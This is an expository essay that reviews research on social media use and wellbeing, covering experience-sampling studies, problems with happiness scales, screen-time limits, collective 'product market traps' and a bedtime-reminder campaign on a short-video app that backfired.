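The researchers tested whether low mood led people to use Facebook and found that it didn't. Loneliness did predict more Facebook use, but controlling for it left the link between use and mood intact. The result still calls for caution because the researchers recruited with flyers for a study on Facebook, so participants could guess what it was about. The link was also absent when people had little recent direct contact with others and strongest when they had a lot. Perhaps spending time with others makes people compare themselves more, as Kross and colleagues suggest, but someone who turns to Facebook after seeing friends may also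 feel worse because the friends have gone home.

Later studies have mostly found weak links or none. In *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents' Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions*, Colasante, Faulkner and colleagues (2024) asked 154 Canadians aged 12 to 15 about their social media use and emotions four times a day for two weeks. Browsing predicted slightly stronger negative emotions at the next prompt, a few hours later, but not at the same prompt. Posting predicted no change. The browsing result is odd if upsetting posts are the cause, because their effect should be strongest soon after people see them.

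*Bidirectional associations between smartphone usage and momentary well-being in young adults* (Elmer, Fernández and colleagues, 2025) used phone logs, so its measure of phone use did not depend on memory. The study combined a Spanish sample of 225 people with two small Dutch ones, for nearly 12,000 answers. People who had used their phones more than usual in the hour before a prompt, especially for social media, tended to report a slightly lower mood and more loneliness. When people felt lonelier, they also tended to use their phones more in the hour after. The standardised associations ranged from 0.00 to 0.08 in size. The 2013 finding, roughly converted to the same scale, is just above the top of that range, so better measurement of phone use has not revealed a large effect that the earlier method missed.

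The effects look larger in *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht, 2024). The researchers prompted 252 American Twitter users five times a day for a week in 2021 and asked whether they had used Twitter in the past half hour. When people had, their wellbeing was 0.10 SD lower and their outrage 0.19 SD higher, but their sense of belonging was 0.11 SD higher. For comparison, seeing someone in person went with 0.15 SD higher wellbeing. Using Twitter to escape from stressful events went with a 0.25 SD drop in wellbeing, while scrolling the feed went with a 0.08 SD drop.

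Participants rated their emotions over the same half hour in which they had used Twitter, so the study can't show which came first. The result for escapism is especially hard to interpret, because people who want to escape from stress already feel bad. Participants had used Twitter in only about 27% of the half hours sampled, so even if it caused the whole drop of 0.10 SD, an effect confined to those periods would lower a user's average mood by about 0.03 SD. That is roughly half the improvement from leaving Facebook in 2020, although the units differ slightly, since one SD measures variation between separate answers and the other measures variation between people.

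### Individual effects and noise

The average effect can be near zero even when each person's effect is real and consistent. Suppose scrolling reliably lowers Maya's happiness by half a point and raises Tom's by the same amount. Their average effect is zero, which is wrong for both of them. A recommender could in principle learn each user's own effect, b(i), and treat Maya and Tom differently.

Beyens and colleagues found apparent differences in how social media use affected the happiness of 63 pupils aged 14 and 15, based on a week of answers. On average, the pupils were no more or less happy when they had used social media. But 46% felt better after passive use, meaning reading or watching without posting, while 10% felt worse and 44% showed little change. The researchers counted a pupil as feeling better if the correlation between use and happiness was above 0.1, and worse if it was below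 -0.1.

That cut-off is small compared with the noise, since a correlation based on 35 answers, about the average per pupil, has a typical chance error of 0.17. If every pupil had the same true correlation of 0.1, chance would make about 50% of them appear to feel better, 12% worse and 38% neither, which is close to the reported split. This calculation treats the figures as ordinary correlations, and it would overstate the noise if the model had pulled extreme values towards the average. Chance would also struggle to explain the most positive pupil's correlation of 0.68. A statistical test found that the slopes for passive use varied more than chance would predict. But Valkenburg and colleagues, all of whom worked on the earlier study, have since called that kind of test suboptimal, because allowing slopes to vary almost always improves a model's fit. Some pupils probably did respond differently,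 but the percentages are poor evidence of how many.

In its larger study, the team sent each of 387 adolescents 126 prompts over three weeks. The average effect of browsing on wellbeing was 0.00, and the slopes for individual participants ranged from −0.30 to 0.35. About 20% of participants had a slope below −0.05, and about 20% had one above 0.05. At most 5% had a statistically significant negative slope and at most 3% had a significant positive one, when chance alone would produce about 2.5% of each. Valkenburg and colleagues say that for people with fewer than 50 answers, only slopes of 0.20 or more reached significance.

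For a single person, the number of answers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a standardised slope b is roughly:

n ≈ 8 / b²

Detecting a slope of 0.20 takes 200 answers, or about a month at six a day. Detecting a slope of 0.05 takes 3,200, or almost a year and a half of answering every prompt, and by then both the app and the adolescent would probably have changed. In practice it would take even more answers, because moods a few hours apart resemble each other, so each answer adds less information than an independent one would.

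Some evidence suggests that the variation is not all noise. In the same team's data, browsing had a negative effect on the wellbeing of 25% of adolescents who felt envy while browsing, compared with 13% of those who did not. Estimating each person's slope twice, from alternate weeks, would test this more directly by showing whether the same people had negative slopes both times.

A longer Dutch study found many more negative results. Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, collected 44,211 diaries from 479 adolescents over 100 days, asking them once a day about their wellbeing, self-esteem and closeness to friends. For 60% of participants, heavier social media use was associated only with negative changes. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, explains that for this group at least two of the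 three outcomes were worse and none was better. Another 13.6% had both better and worse outcomes.

Noise is a weak explanation for this result, since it would produce consistently positive patterns about as often as negative ones, but fewer than one participant in ten had a consistently positive pattern. Reverse causation is a stronger explanation. A boy who is ill at home on a Sunday may watch more TikTok, feel worse, think less of himself and feel further from his friends, and his diary will record three negative outcomes that TikTok did not cause. Unlike several prompts a day, a daily diary can't separate the morning's mood from the evening's scrolling. Reverse causation could also explain the differences between platforms. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram were associated with worse outcomes, and Snapchat and WhatsApp with neutral or better ones, but as Bernard notes, teenagers may message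 their friends more on days when they already feel close to them.

### Daily texts in the 2018 Facebook experiment

Random assignment removes this problem, and the 2018 deactivation experiment combined it with daily text messages about mood. Allcott and colleagues found that people who had left Facebook gave slightly more positive answers to the texts than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The improvement in the final survey, 0.09 SD, was statistically significant.

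The gap between the text and survey results may mean very little. With 1,661 people in two equal groups, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by about 0.05 standard deviations, before adjusting for earlier answers. If leaving Facebook improved the text answers half as much as it improved the survey answers, the experiment would usually have failed to detect it.

Or the final survey may have overstated the benefit. People who have just spent a month without Facebook may answer questions about their wellbeing based on what they think the month did for them. That belief is less likely to affect their reply to a text asking how they feel at that moment. Both measures could also be accurate, because the survey covered people's judgement of their lives as well as their mood, and someone can be more satisfied with how they spend their time without feeling happier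 from hour to hour.

The experiment can't show which explanation is correct, but a platform's choice of measure could change its conclusion. If Facebook had tested the same change, a guardrail based on the texts would have shown no clear effect, while one based on the survey would have shown a clear improvement. A platform should therefore choose its measure before it sees the results.

### Mood answers as a ranking signal

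A platform could train a model to predict people's mood from what they have just seen, then add that prediction to its value formula. But mood also affects what people choose to see, and this reverse causation would distort the rankings. People who have just been through a breakup listen to sad songs, so the songs would predict low mood even if they were comforting, and the system would start to withhold them. The platform could avoid this by showing some content at random and training the model only on data from that content, though the people in the test would get a worse feed.

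The prompts can also change the behavior and feelings they are meant to measure. People pick up their phones to answer each prompt and may then open Instagram. Frequent questions about loneliness may make people think about it more. The studies above can't show how large these effects are because every participant received prompts. A platform could find out by sending some users fewer prompts and comparing their logged use with that of other users.

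Fatigue would be worse on a platform than in a study. Colasante and colleagues paid participants a dollar for each completed prompt and still got answers to only 72% of the prompts. The Twitter users, who could earn up to $25, answered about 25 of 35 prompts. Unpaid users would answer far fewer, and the ones who continued might be unusually patient or content.

Even willing users would give a platform too few answers to rank individual items. Someone who answers a prompt after half an hour of short videos may have watched sixty of them, and the platform can't tell from the answer which one mattered. If one video shifts mood by 0.01 SD, the platform would have to choose at random who sees it and collect 160,000 answers per group, the same number as for a ranking change of that size. Most videos never reach that many viewers. The platform would have to pool answers across broad types of content,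 such as street arguments or baking lessons, and would then give a cruel argument and a funny one the same mood score.

A system optimised for these answers could raise its score without improving wellbeing. If prompts appear at the end of a session, it can put a cheerful clip last, whatever it showed before. Random timing makes this harder, but the system could still score well by keeping people amused at every moment, even if they regret the evening the next day. Its score could also rise if unhappy users closed the app before a prompt arrived, leaving only happier users to answer. Sending prompts outside the app, at random times over the following day, would reduce these incentives. But the answers would then also reflect everything else that happened that day, so the platform would need more of them.

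Most of these difficulties are smaller if the platform uses experience sampling only as an audit. It can send the same prompts to randomly chosen users of the old and new feeds and keep the answers away from the ranking system. In the data from Beyens and colleagues, lasting differences between pupils accounted for about a third of the variation in happiness, and changes within each pupil accounted for the rest. Averaging 35 answers per person removes nearly all of the variation within each person. An audit that sampled each person for a week would therefore need about a third as many people as one that asked each person once, although it would collect roughly twelve times as many answers. Sampling for a week before the feed changes would reduce the number of people further, provided their moods did not drift much from one week to the next.

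## The dispute over happiness and satisfaction scales

The effect sizes in the deactivation and experience-sampling studies come from averaging people's answers as if they were quantities. In the 2020 election experiments, a step from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often" counted the same as a step from "often" to "all of the time". Critics, many of them economists, object that nobody knows whether those steps are equal. Happiness has no unit, so when someone answers "7 out of 10" we can safely infer only that they feel better than they would if they answered 6. Such data are ordinal, meaning that they give the order of the answers but not the distances between them, and an average depends on those distances.

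### Two feeds and three answers

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that which of two groups comes out happier can depend on the distances between answer options, which the scales don't measure. If a platform surveys 100 users of its old feed and 100 users of a new one, for example, the group that appears happier could change with the distances the platform assumes.

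| Feed | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average with scores 0, 1, 2 | Average with scores 0, 1.5, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | 60 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| New | 30 | 35 | 35 | 1.05 | 1.23 |

If the three answers are equally spaced, the new feed has the higher average score. If "pretty happy" is three quarters of the way up the scale, the old feed does, although nobody has changed their answer. The averages are equal when "pretty happy" scores 1.2. The order can reverse because the new feed has more people at both ends of the scale. If it had fewer people at the bottom and more at the top, its average could not be lower under any three scores that rise with happiness.

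Even then, Bond and Lang would not accept the ranking, because people who give the same answer may feel differently. The ranking holds regardless of those differences only if nobody in the happier group chooses the lowest answer, nobody in the other group chooses the highest, and at least as many people in the happier group choose the highest answer as choose the middle one in the other group. Real surveys almost never meet these conditions.

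Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. The ranking is then secure only if both curves have exactly the same spread. If the group with the higher mean also has the wider spread, stretching the unhappy end of the scale will eventually reverse the order. Bond and Lang (2018), in an online appendix with the same title, give the amount of stretching needed:

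c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

Here μ is a group's mean, σ is its SD, and a larger c means a more lopsided scale. Fitting bell curves to the two feeds gives a mean of 0.58 and an SD of 1.10 for the new feed, and 0.50 and 0.59 for the old one, so c is about 0.18. This is a mild stretch, which would move the new group's mean from the 50th to the 46th percentile of its own distribution. For comparison, the mean US income is at the 74th percentile. Bond and Lang applied the method to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and reversed all of them, though some took much more stretching than others.

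A platform can avoid part of the problem by reporting how many users gave each answer. It would then have to decide whether 15 more very happy users outweigh 10 more unhappy ones, a decision it makes without anyone noticing when it reports only an average.

### How strange a scale has to be

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, accept that respacing can reverse many results and ask how extreme it has to be. They measure the distance from equal spacing as:

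C = SD of the gaps between answers / largest SD the gaps could have

C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap covers the whole scale. In the example, the feeds tie when the lower gap is 60% of the scale and the upper gap is 40%, which gives a C of 0.2. Scoring "pretty happy" at 1.5 gives a C of 0.5.

To find out which values of C are realistic, the researchers asked 1,127 people in the US and UK to arrange the answers to a 0–10 life satisfaction question along a line, at the distances they had in mind when answering. The average C was about 0.17, and few people were above 0.5. More than a third said they had meant the gaps to be equal. Other methods gave similar results, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height with their height in centimetres. By this standard, the tie between the two feeds is barely plausible and the 1.5 scoring is far less so,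 although people may space three phrases differently from eleven numbers.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Some respacing could reverse the sign of about 60% of the estimates, but a plausible respacing could reverse only about 25%. The papers' main results almost never changed sign under plausible respacing if they were significant at the 5% level. However, plausible respacing could remove the statistical significance of about 85% of the main results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, while 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stayed significant under any respacing. The 2020 result for Facebook, with a p-value below 0.001, is therefore probably safe from this objection. The result for Instagram is less secure, because its p-value was 0.016 even before the correction for multiple outcomes.

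Comparisons of effect sizes also depend on the assumed spacing between scale points. Under plausible alternative spacings, the ratio of the estimated harm of unemployment to the benefit of extra income ranged from about 2 to 5. The estimate that leaving Facebook has a little over a fifth of the effect of psychological therapy is probably similarly uncertain.

Some methods don't require the answers to be equally spaced. A platform could compare medians, since respacing the answers can't change which user is in the middle, but in the example the median user of both feeds is "pretty happy". Kaiser and Lepinteur also mention a proposal by Liu and Netzer to use response times. People tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the border between two answers, so response times give some information about differences within a category. An app can record them without any extra effort from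 the user.

### Answers that predict later choices

Another way to test the answers is to see whether they predict what people do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed people for 20 to 34 years in Germany, the UK and Australia. They tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted whether they would move, separate, change jobs or go to hospital by the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single satisfaction score predicted the outcome better than a set of facts about the person, including income, education and employment.

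Some of the margins were tiny. The model with the satisfaction score explained 9.1% of the variation in moving house in Germany, and the model with the facts explained 8.9%. The gap was wider for British workers leaving their jobs, at 4.4% against 2.0%. Still, a single score that can explain as much variation as all those facts must contain real information.

The chance of leaving also fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose, which suggests that people space their answers fairly evenly. This evidence is weaker, because the chance of leaving may not rise steadily with unhappiness. If people put up with a mildly bad job for years and leave only when it becomes unbearable, a straight-line relationship between their answers and their departures would imply that the answers were unevenly spaced.

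### One person's 75 and another's 65

Equal spacing within each person's scale would not make two people's answers comparable. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, describe each person's use of a scale with two numbers:

Answer = shifter + stretcher × feeling

The shifter captures how generously someone rates, and the stretcher captures how much of the scale they use. Suppose Priya has a shifter of 5 and a stretcher of 1, while Jonas has a shifter of 30 and a stretcher of 0.5. When both feel 50 on a common scale from 0 to 100, both answer 55. When both improve to 70, Priya answers 75 and Jonas answers 65, so the same improvement raises her answer twice as much as his.

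The researchers estimated these numbers with calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is or how good a fictional person's life is. They asked 3,358 people on Amazon's marketplace for online tasks 18 of these questions. People who gave higher ratings on them also tended to rate their own wellbeing higher. Correcting for this barely changed the links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of the links for anxiety. The researchers also tested the correction on people's ratings of their own height, and it brought those ratings closer to their real height.

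Comparing each person with their own average, as experience-sampling studies do, removes a constant shifter but leaves the stretcher and any change in the shifter over time. When people answered the calibration questions again about seven weeks later, only about 55% of the variation in shifters had persisted, against 89% for stretchers. Barrington-Leigh (2024) also found that some people use only a few favourite numbers on the scale, a habit that doesn't fit the equation, and that education helps predict who does this.

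The questionnaire can also change the answers. Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone found that people rate their lives lower if an interviewer has just asked them about politics. Bond and Lang note that in a long-running American survey, the question about marital happiness has come just before the one about general happiness in every year except 1972, which may lead people to give their marriages more weight when they answer the second question. A British survey changed the wording of its satisfaction question in 2001 and added faces to the scale, and Bond and Lang discarded that year's data. If a platform redesigned its survey and its feed in the same week, it could easily mistake the effect of one change for the effect of the other.

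### Standards that move

The standards people use to rate their lives can also change. Suppose a widower rates his life 6 out of 10 before he starts using a companion chatbot, and 6 again a year later. The chatbot may never have helped him. It may have helped at first, until he got used to it and the benefit faded, which psychologists call adaptation. Or he may still feel better but rate his life more strictly, so that what he would once have called a 7 is now a 6 and the survey doesn't show the benefit. Fabian (2019), in *Adaptation or Scale-Norming?*, reports signs of this shift in standards in two studies, with 277 and 1,050 people.

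Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, try to correct for changing standards by asking people how satisfied they used to be. If people now remember an earlier year as a 5 but answered 7 at the time, their standard has probably risen. The corrected figures show that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, although their reported satisfaction stayed flat. Ukrainians reported about the same satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, before Russia's full-scale invasion, but the corrected figures show a clear fall.

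The correction's accuracy depends on how well people remember the past. Prati and Senik's earlier paper, *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, found that people who feel happy today tend to think they are happier than they used to be. The 2026 method allows for memory errors, but Prati and Senik acknowledge that no study has conclusively separated changing standards from real adaptation.

Plant (2019) argues in *The measurement of wellbeing* that if people reset their scales, their scores would recover after every kind of misfortune. In fact, scores recover after some life events and not others, and less after severe disability than after mild disability. This is good evidence against the idea that people come to rate any situation as normal. But it doesn't rule out small changes in standards, and the effects of social media are small enough for such changes to matter.

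### Mood, satisfaction and symptoms compared

These problems matter more for some surveys than for others. Plant gives figures for affect and life satisfaction. The entries for symptom scales are rougher and are based on how the scales work.

| Measure | Agreement between repeated answers | Time to answer | How soon it can change | Sensitivity to a product change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affect | Correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 over two weeks | Seconds for one prompt, about 40 minutes for a diary of the previous day | Within hours | Best soon after use, but noisy |
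| Life satisfaction | 0.5 to 0.7 over two weeks or less, 0.65 over one or two years | About 30 seconds | Usually over months | Low, because work, health and family matter more |
| Symptom scales, such as the PHQ-9 | Usually better than a single question, because errors partly cancel across questions | A few minutes | Over weeks | Low for people with no symptoms |

Repeated answers about mood can differ even with a perfect measure, because mood really does change within two weeks. But random error increases the number of people a platform needs for a test. That number is inversely proportional to the measure's reliability, the share of variation that isn't error, so a question with a reliability of 0.5 needs 1.8 times as many people as one with 0.9. Mood also varies with the day of the week, while life satisfaction does not, so a platform that audits mood should survey both groups on the same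 days.

Life satisfaction is probably too slow and too broad a measure for judging a single ranking change. In the studies that Kaiser and Lepinteur pooled, unemployment was associated with a drop of 0.39 SD, about forty times the hypothetical ranking effect of 0.01 SD. Someone with no symptoms can't improve on a symptom scale. But symptom scales record the number of days on which a symptom occurred, which leaves less room for personal standards than a rating such as "very happy" does. They are therefore better suited as a guardrail against serious harm than as a measure of small improvements among people who are mostly well.

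In the 2020 Facebook experiment, happiness improved more than depression or anxiety, which suggests a similar ranking of the measures by sensitivity. But the experiment measured each with a single question rather than a clinical scale, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

### Scales in a randomised comparison

Random assignment deals with many of these objections. As long as similar people respond in both groups, each group will have about the same mix of generous raters, strict raters and people who like round numbers. Both groups also see the same questions in the same order. If standards rise across the country during the study, they rise in both groups.

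Unequal spacing between scale points can still matter when a product moves some people up and others down, as the new feed did. The average will overstate a product's benefit if people who use more of the scale also benefit more from the product, because their improvements count for more, as Priya's counts twice as much as Jonas's.

The most serious remaining problem is that a product can change how people use the scale. Benjamin and colleagues point out that researchers can ignore differences in scale use in an experiment only if the treatment doesn't affect them. Instagram could easily affect them, because it shows people other people's lives. Suppose leaving Instagram doesn't change how people feel but gives them a more modest idea of a perfect life, so they rate themselves one point higher out of 100. If answers have an SD of 20 points, that would look like an improvement of 0.05 SD,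 slightly more than the measured effect of leaving Instagram. The error could also go the other way and hide a real benefit. A companion chatbot that is never tired or cross might lead its users to rate their friends more harshly, and a survey could not show whether they enjoyed those friendships any less.

Calibration questions at the end of the experiment would help show whether people's scales had moved. If people who had left Instagram gave higher ratings to the same circle or the same fictional life, their scales had probably moved. Ratings of circles would not reveal a change that affected only judgements about lives. Ratings of fictional lives could reveal it, but they may also differ because people feel more sympathy for the character or imagine different details. With one calibration question, detecting a change of 0.05 SD would take more than 6,000 people per group, though averaging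 several questions would reduce this number.

Behaviour offers a check that doesn't depend on a scale. People who were paid to leave Facebook in 2018 were still using it less after the payments stopped, and a change in how they rated their happiness could not explain this.

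## Time people regret, the price of quitting and late-night use

Several other choices and habits can signal wellbeing without a rating scale. People set limits on their own screen time, which suggests that they regret some of it. They can say how much money they would want in exchange for giving up an app. They also scroll at three in the morning, and probably lose sleep as a result. Researchers have measured all of these signals, but each is easy to misread.

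### Limits people set for themselves

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how much more people use social media than they would have chosen in advance. In spring 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used on their phones for an average of 153 minutes a day.

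At the start, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Nearly everyone else said they used them too much, and on average wanted to cut their use by 34%. Saying so in a survey doesn't commit anyone to act, so the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a feature for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so someone absorbed in YouTube at eleven at night could not raise the limit on the spot. Most people could "snooze" a limit, in many cases after a wait of up to 20 minutes. Setting limits was optional and unpaid.

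In the last three weeks of the study, 78% of the people with the feature still had limits low enough to restrict their usual use. Over 12 weeks, access to the feature cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The limits would have cut it by 53 minutes a day if people had never overridden them. When the researchers offered cash to switch the feature off for three weeks, participants gave up $4.20 on average to keep it. This is good evidence of regret, because people who were content with all the time they spent on the apps would have no reason to give up money to keep the limits.

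The researchers also offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, so people must have valued a good deal of that time at less than $2.50 an hour. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This suggests habit formation, in which using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow.

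The experiment's best-known result, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, comes from a model that combines these findings. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, and Allcott and colleagues assume that this is the whole direct effect of temptation. Habit then adds to it. Judging by how the bonus wore off, an extra minute a day in one three-week period leads to about 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, and about 0.49 in total. Those extra minutes strengthen the habit in turn, so the long-run effect of temptation is:

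24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

That is 31% of 153 minutes. But if habit worked this way, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, and it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day by the final week. The researchers acknowledge this tension and suggest that people may have lost some motivation, or that habits respond differently to payments and to limits. They also point out that most of their alternative assumptions give an effect larger than 31%. A platform estimating how much of its users' time they regret would still be safer starting from the 16%, because it was measured, whereas the 31% is an extrapolation.

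*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, stresses how much people differ. It estimates that self-control problems add more than 100 minutes to daily use for 13% of participants, but fewer than ten for many others. It notes that the data predate the boom in short videos, which may be harder to put down.

A self-set limit is attractive as a signal because it shows that the user wants to spend less time on an app than they otherwise would, which clicks and watch time can't show. But it is much too coarse for ranking, because a 30-minute limit on Instagram doesn't show which posts the user would rather not have seen. It would also miss most of the people it is meant to find. Only 5% of participants were already using an app to limit their phone use, and the 78% who set limits did so after the researchers had walked them through the process.

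A platform that had to reduce the minutes people spend beyond their limits could hide the limit-setting feature or suggest limits so generous that nobody would reach them. Weak screen-time tools are already in dispute. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached EU law (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026), and Computer Weekly reported that the Commission considered the app's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. An outside audit could ask a random sample of users how much they would ideally have used the app. This would avoid the problem of hidden features, but it would again rely on what people say.

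### What it takes to make someone quit

People can value an app and still regret some of the time they spend on it. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. They compare this with estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. Economists usually estimate such values by finding out how much they would have to pay people to give up the product, an amount called willingness to accept.

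If researchers asked people their price for quitting and paid it, people would exaggerate. To prevent this, researchers usually draw the offer at random after the person has answered. Suppose Leila would need at least $40 to leave TikTok for four weeks. If she asks for $60 and the draw is $50, she gets no deal, although she would gladly have taken $50. If she asks for $20 and the draw is $30, she has to leave for less than the $40 she needs. Her best answer is $40, because her answer affects only whether she accepts the offer, not its size.

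Leila's price for quitting TikTok can be high even if it makes her feel slightly worse. She may value things that a mood survey doesn't cover, such as hearing about a party. The craving that leads other people to set limits may also raise her price. Or she may dread being the only one of her friends who has left. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, designed an experiment to isolate this last reason.

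The researchers recruited American college students in 2023 and asked them for three valuations, each covering four weeks. The first was the payment students required to leave TikTok or Instagram while everyone else stayed. The second was the payment they required to leave once the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to do the same. The third was the value they placed on a collective deactivation, in which all participating students, including themselves, would leave together. They could demand payment for this or give up money to make it happen.

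| Average among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment required to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment required when others have been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Value placed on everyone quitting | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The same students who wanted $55 to leave TikTok would, on average, pay $24 to be rid of it. Felton's notation for one person quitting and everyone quitting shows how both can be true. W(stay, quit), for example, would be a student's wellbeing if she stays and the others quit. Reading the dollar amounts as differences in wellbeing:

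W(stay, stay) − W(quit, stay) = $55

W(stay, stay) − W(quit, quit) = −$24

Subtracting the second line from the first gives W(quit, quit) − W(quit, stay) = $79. This is how much better off a student without TikTok expects to be if the others have left too, which trials of individuals can't measure. If a world without TikTok counts as zero, using it along with everyone else is worth −$24 and being the only one without it is worth −$79. Each student therefore keeps the app, since losing $24 is better than losing $79. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, where people use a product but would be better off if nobody did.

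The standard method produces a value of $55 per user for TikTok because it compares using the app with being left out, and the app's popularity makes being left out so unpleasant. The method also counts people who never joined as unaffected. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), 83% of the participating students who didn't use TikTok would pay something for the others to leave.

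Students still wanted payment (the $39 in the table) to leave TikTok, even after hearing that the researchers had asked the others to leave too. This suggests that the trap would be hard to escape by agreement, and that a campus that gave up TikTok by mutual promise might drift back. But the students knew that some of the others would probably refuse, so part of the $39 may be the value of keeping up with those who stayed.

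The evidence that a trap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. The researchers told students that the collective deactivation would go ahead only if two thirds of their university signed up, and students asked about Instagram put the chance of this at about 45%. Students who thought the deactivation was more likely also valued it more, so doubt probably made the estimates of the trap's size too low. To test whether students were instead expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone habits, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, where being the only non-user is a small disadvantage. Students did not want those apps to disappear.

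Selection bias is harder to deal with, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. In the 2023 version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues report that 42% of the Instagram users who refused said they didn't want to be without their account while their friends were still there. These people may have been the most trapped, or they may have been the ones who liked Instagram most.

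When the researchers asked students directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57% of Instagram users. The payments gave the opposite ranking, with a larger share of TikTok users wanting their app gone. The two measures agreed fairly well for individual students, according to Bursztyn and colleagues, but the dollar averages are too fragile to rank one app against another. For Instagram, an average of $6, with fewer than half of users willing to pay, is weak evidence that the typical user is trapped.

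These prices are also in some tension with the deactivation experiments, in which people who left Facebook while their friends stayed felt slightly better. If being left out were as bad as the prices imply, they might have felt worse. Perhaps they lost something that mood questions don't cover. But the prices measure what students expect from quitting, and people may overestimate how much they will miss. Among users who wished their platform didn't exist, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram named fear of missing out as their main reason for staying, and Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that these fears could be based on misperceptions.

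The price of quitting alone, while everyone else stays, would be a very poor target for a platform. A company can raise it by improving the product or by making life worse for people without it, and the price doesn't distinguish between the two. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones showing messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which makes it obvious who lacks an iPhone. The price also depends on where everyone else is. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps much more when they expected a ban to remove all of TikTok's American users than when only one person was leaving. Asking about everyone quitting together is more informative, but a platform can't ask that of one user at a time in a feed and act on the answer. The question belongs in an occasional survey, preferably one that the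 company doesn't run.

### A campaign to send people to bed

Every platform already logs late-night use, so measuring it requires no surveys or payments. The European Commission treats the time minors spend on TikTok at night as an indicator of compulsive use, and in its preliminary finding it faulted the company for disregarding this indicator. One large platform tried to reduce late-night use, which seems a modest and sensible goal, but increased it instead.

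Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps, which has over 400 million daily users. The company had 28 celebrities record friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For eight days in spring 2022 it promoted the clips to a random 10% of users between 1 and 5 a.m. It did so by adding a constant to each clip's ranking score:

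Score = usual score + boost

The boost made a reminder more likely to appear and ended once the user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 users from the promoted group with 100,000 users outside it.

About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. Late-night use in the whole group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Among people who never opened the app at night, use did not differ significantly between the two groups, as one would expect if the night-time clips were the cause.

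Luo and colleagues trace the effect to the recommender's own learning:

1. Before the campaign, the system underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. It showed them little of it, so it collected few responses that could have corrected the mistake.
2. The boost put a celebrity in front of them, and some responded with interest.
3. The system treated these responses as it would any others, and updated its picture of what each user liked.
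4. After the campaign, it gave them more of the content that celebrity fans tend to watch, and they stayed longer.

The system recorded only how viewers behaved, whatever the clip's message, so their responses to a reminder to stop watching became evidence about what would keep them watching.

The changes in people's feeds fit this account reasonably well. Games, anime and sports took up a larger share, and books, cars and farming a smaller one. Categories more closely associated with celebrity content in users' feeds before the campaign generally gained more. Live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't rank, gained no viewing time. If the clips had merely made people fonder of the app, viewing time for live streams would probably have risen too.

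Other details fit less well. The share of celebrity content grew by only 0.6% in the eight weeks after the campaign, while the share of games grew by 3.9%. This may be because people who stay up late watch different things, so the extra late-night use could have caused some of the shift in their feeds rather than resulted from it. Luo and colleagues also predicted that the system would learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates lean that way, but the differences between groups of users are not statistically significant. The increase in use is well established because the company assigned users at random. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the feeds and did not observe the system updating.

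The size of the effect on individual viewers is also uncertain. If the reminders caused the entire increase, receiving one raised late-night use by about 93% of the sample's average. That average includes people who are asleep by 1 a.m., so the increase relative to the viewers' own habits was probably smaller. It would still be remarkably large for a half-minute video.

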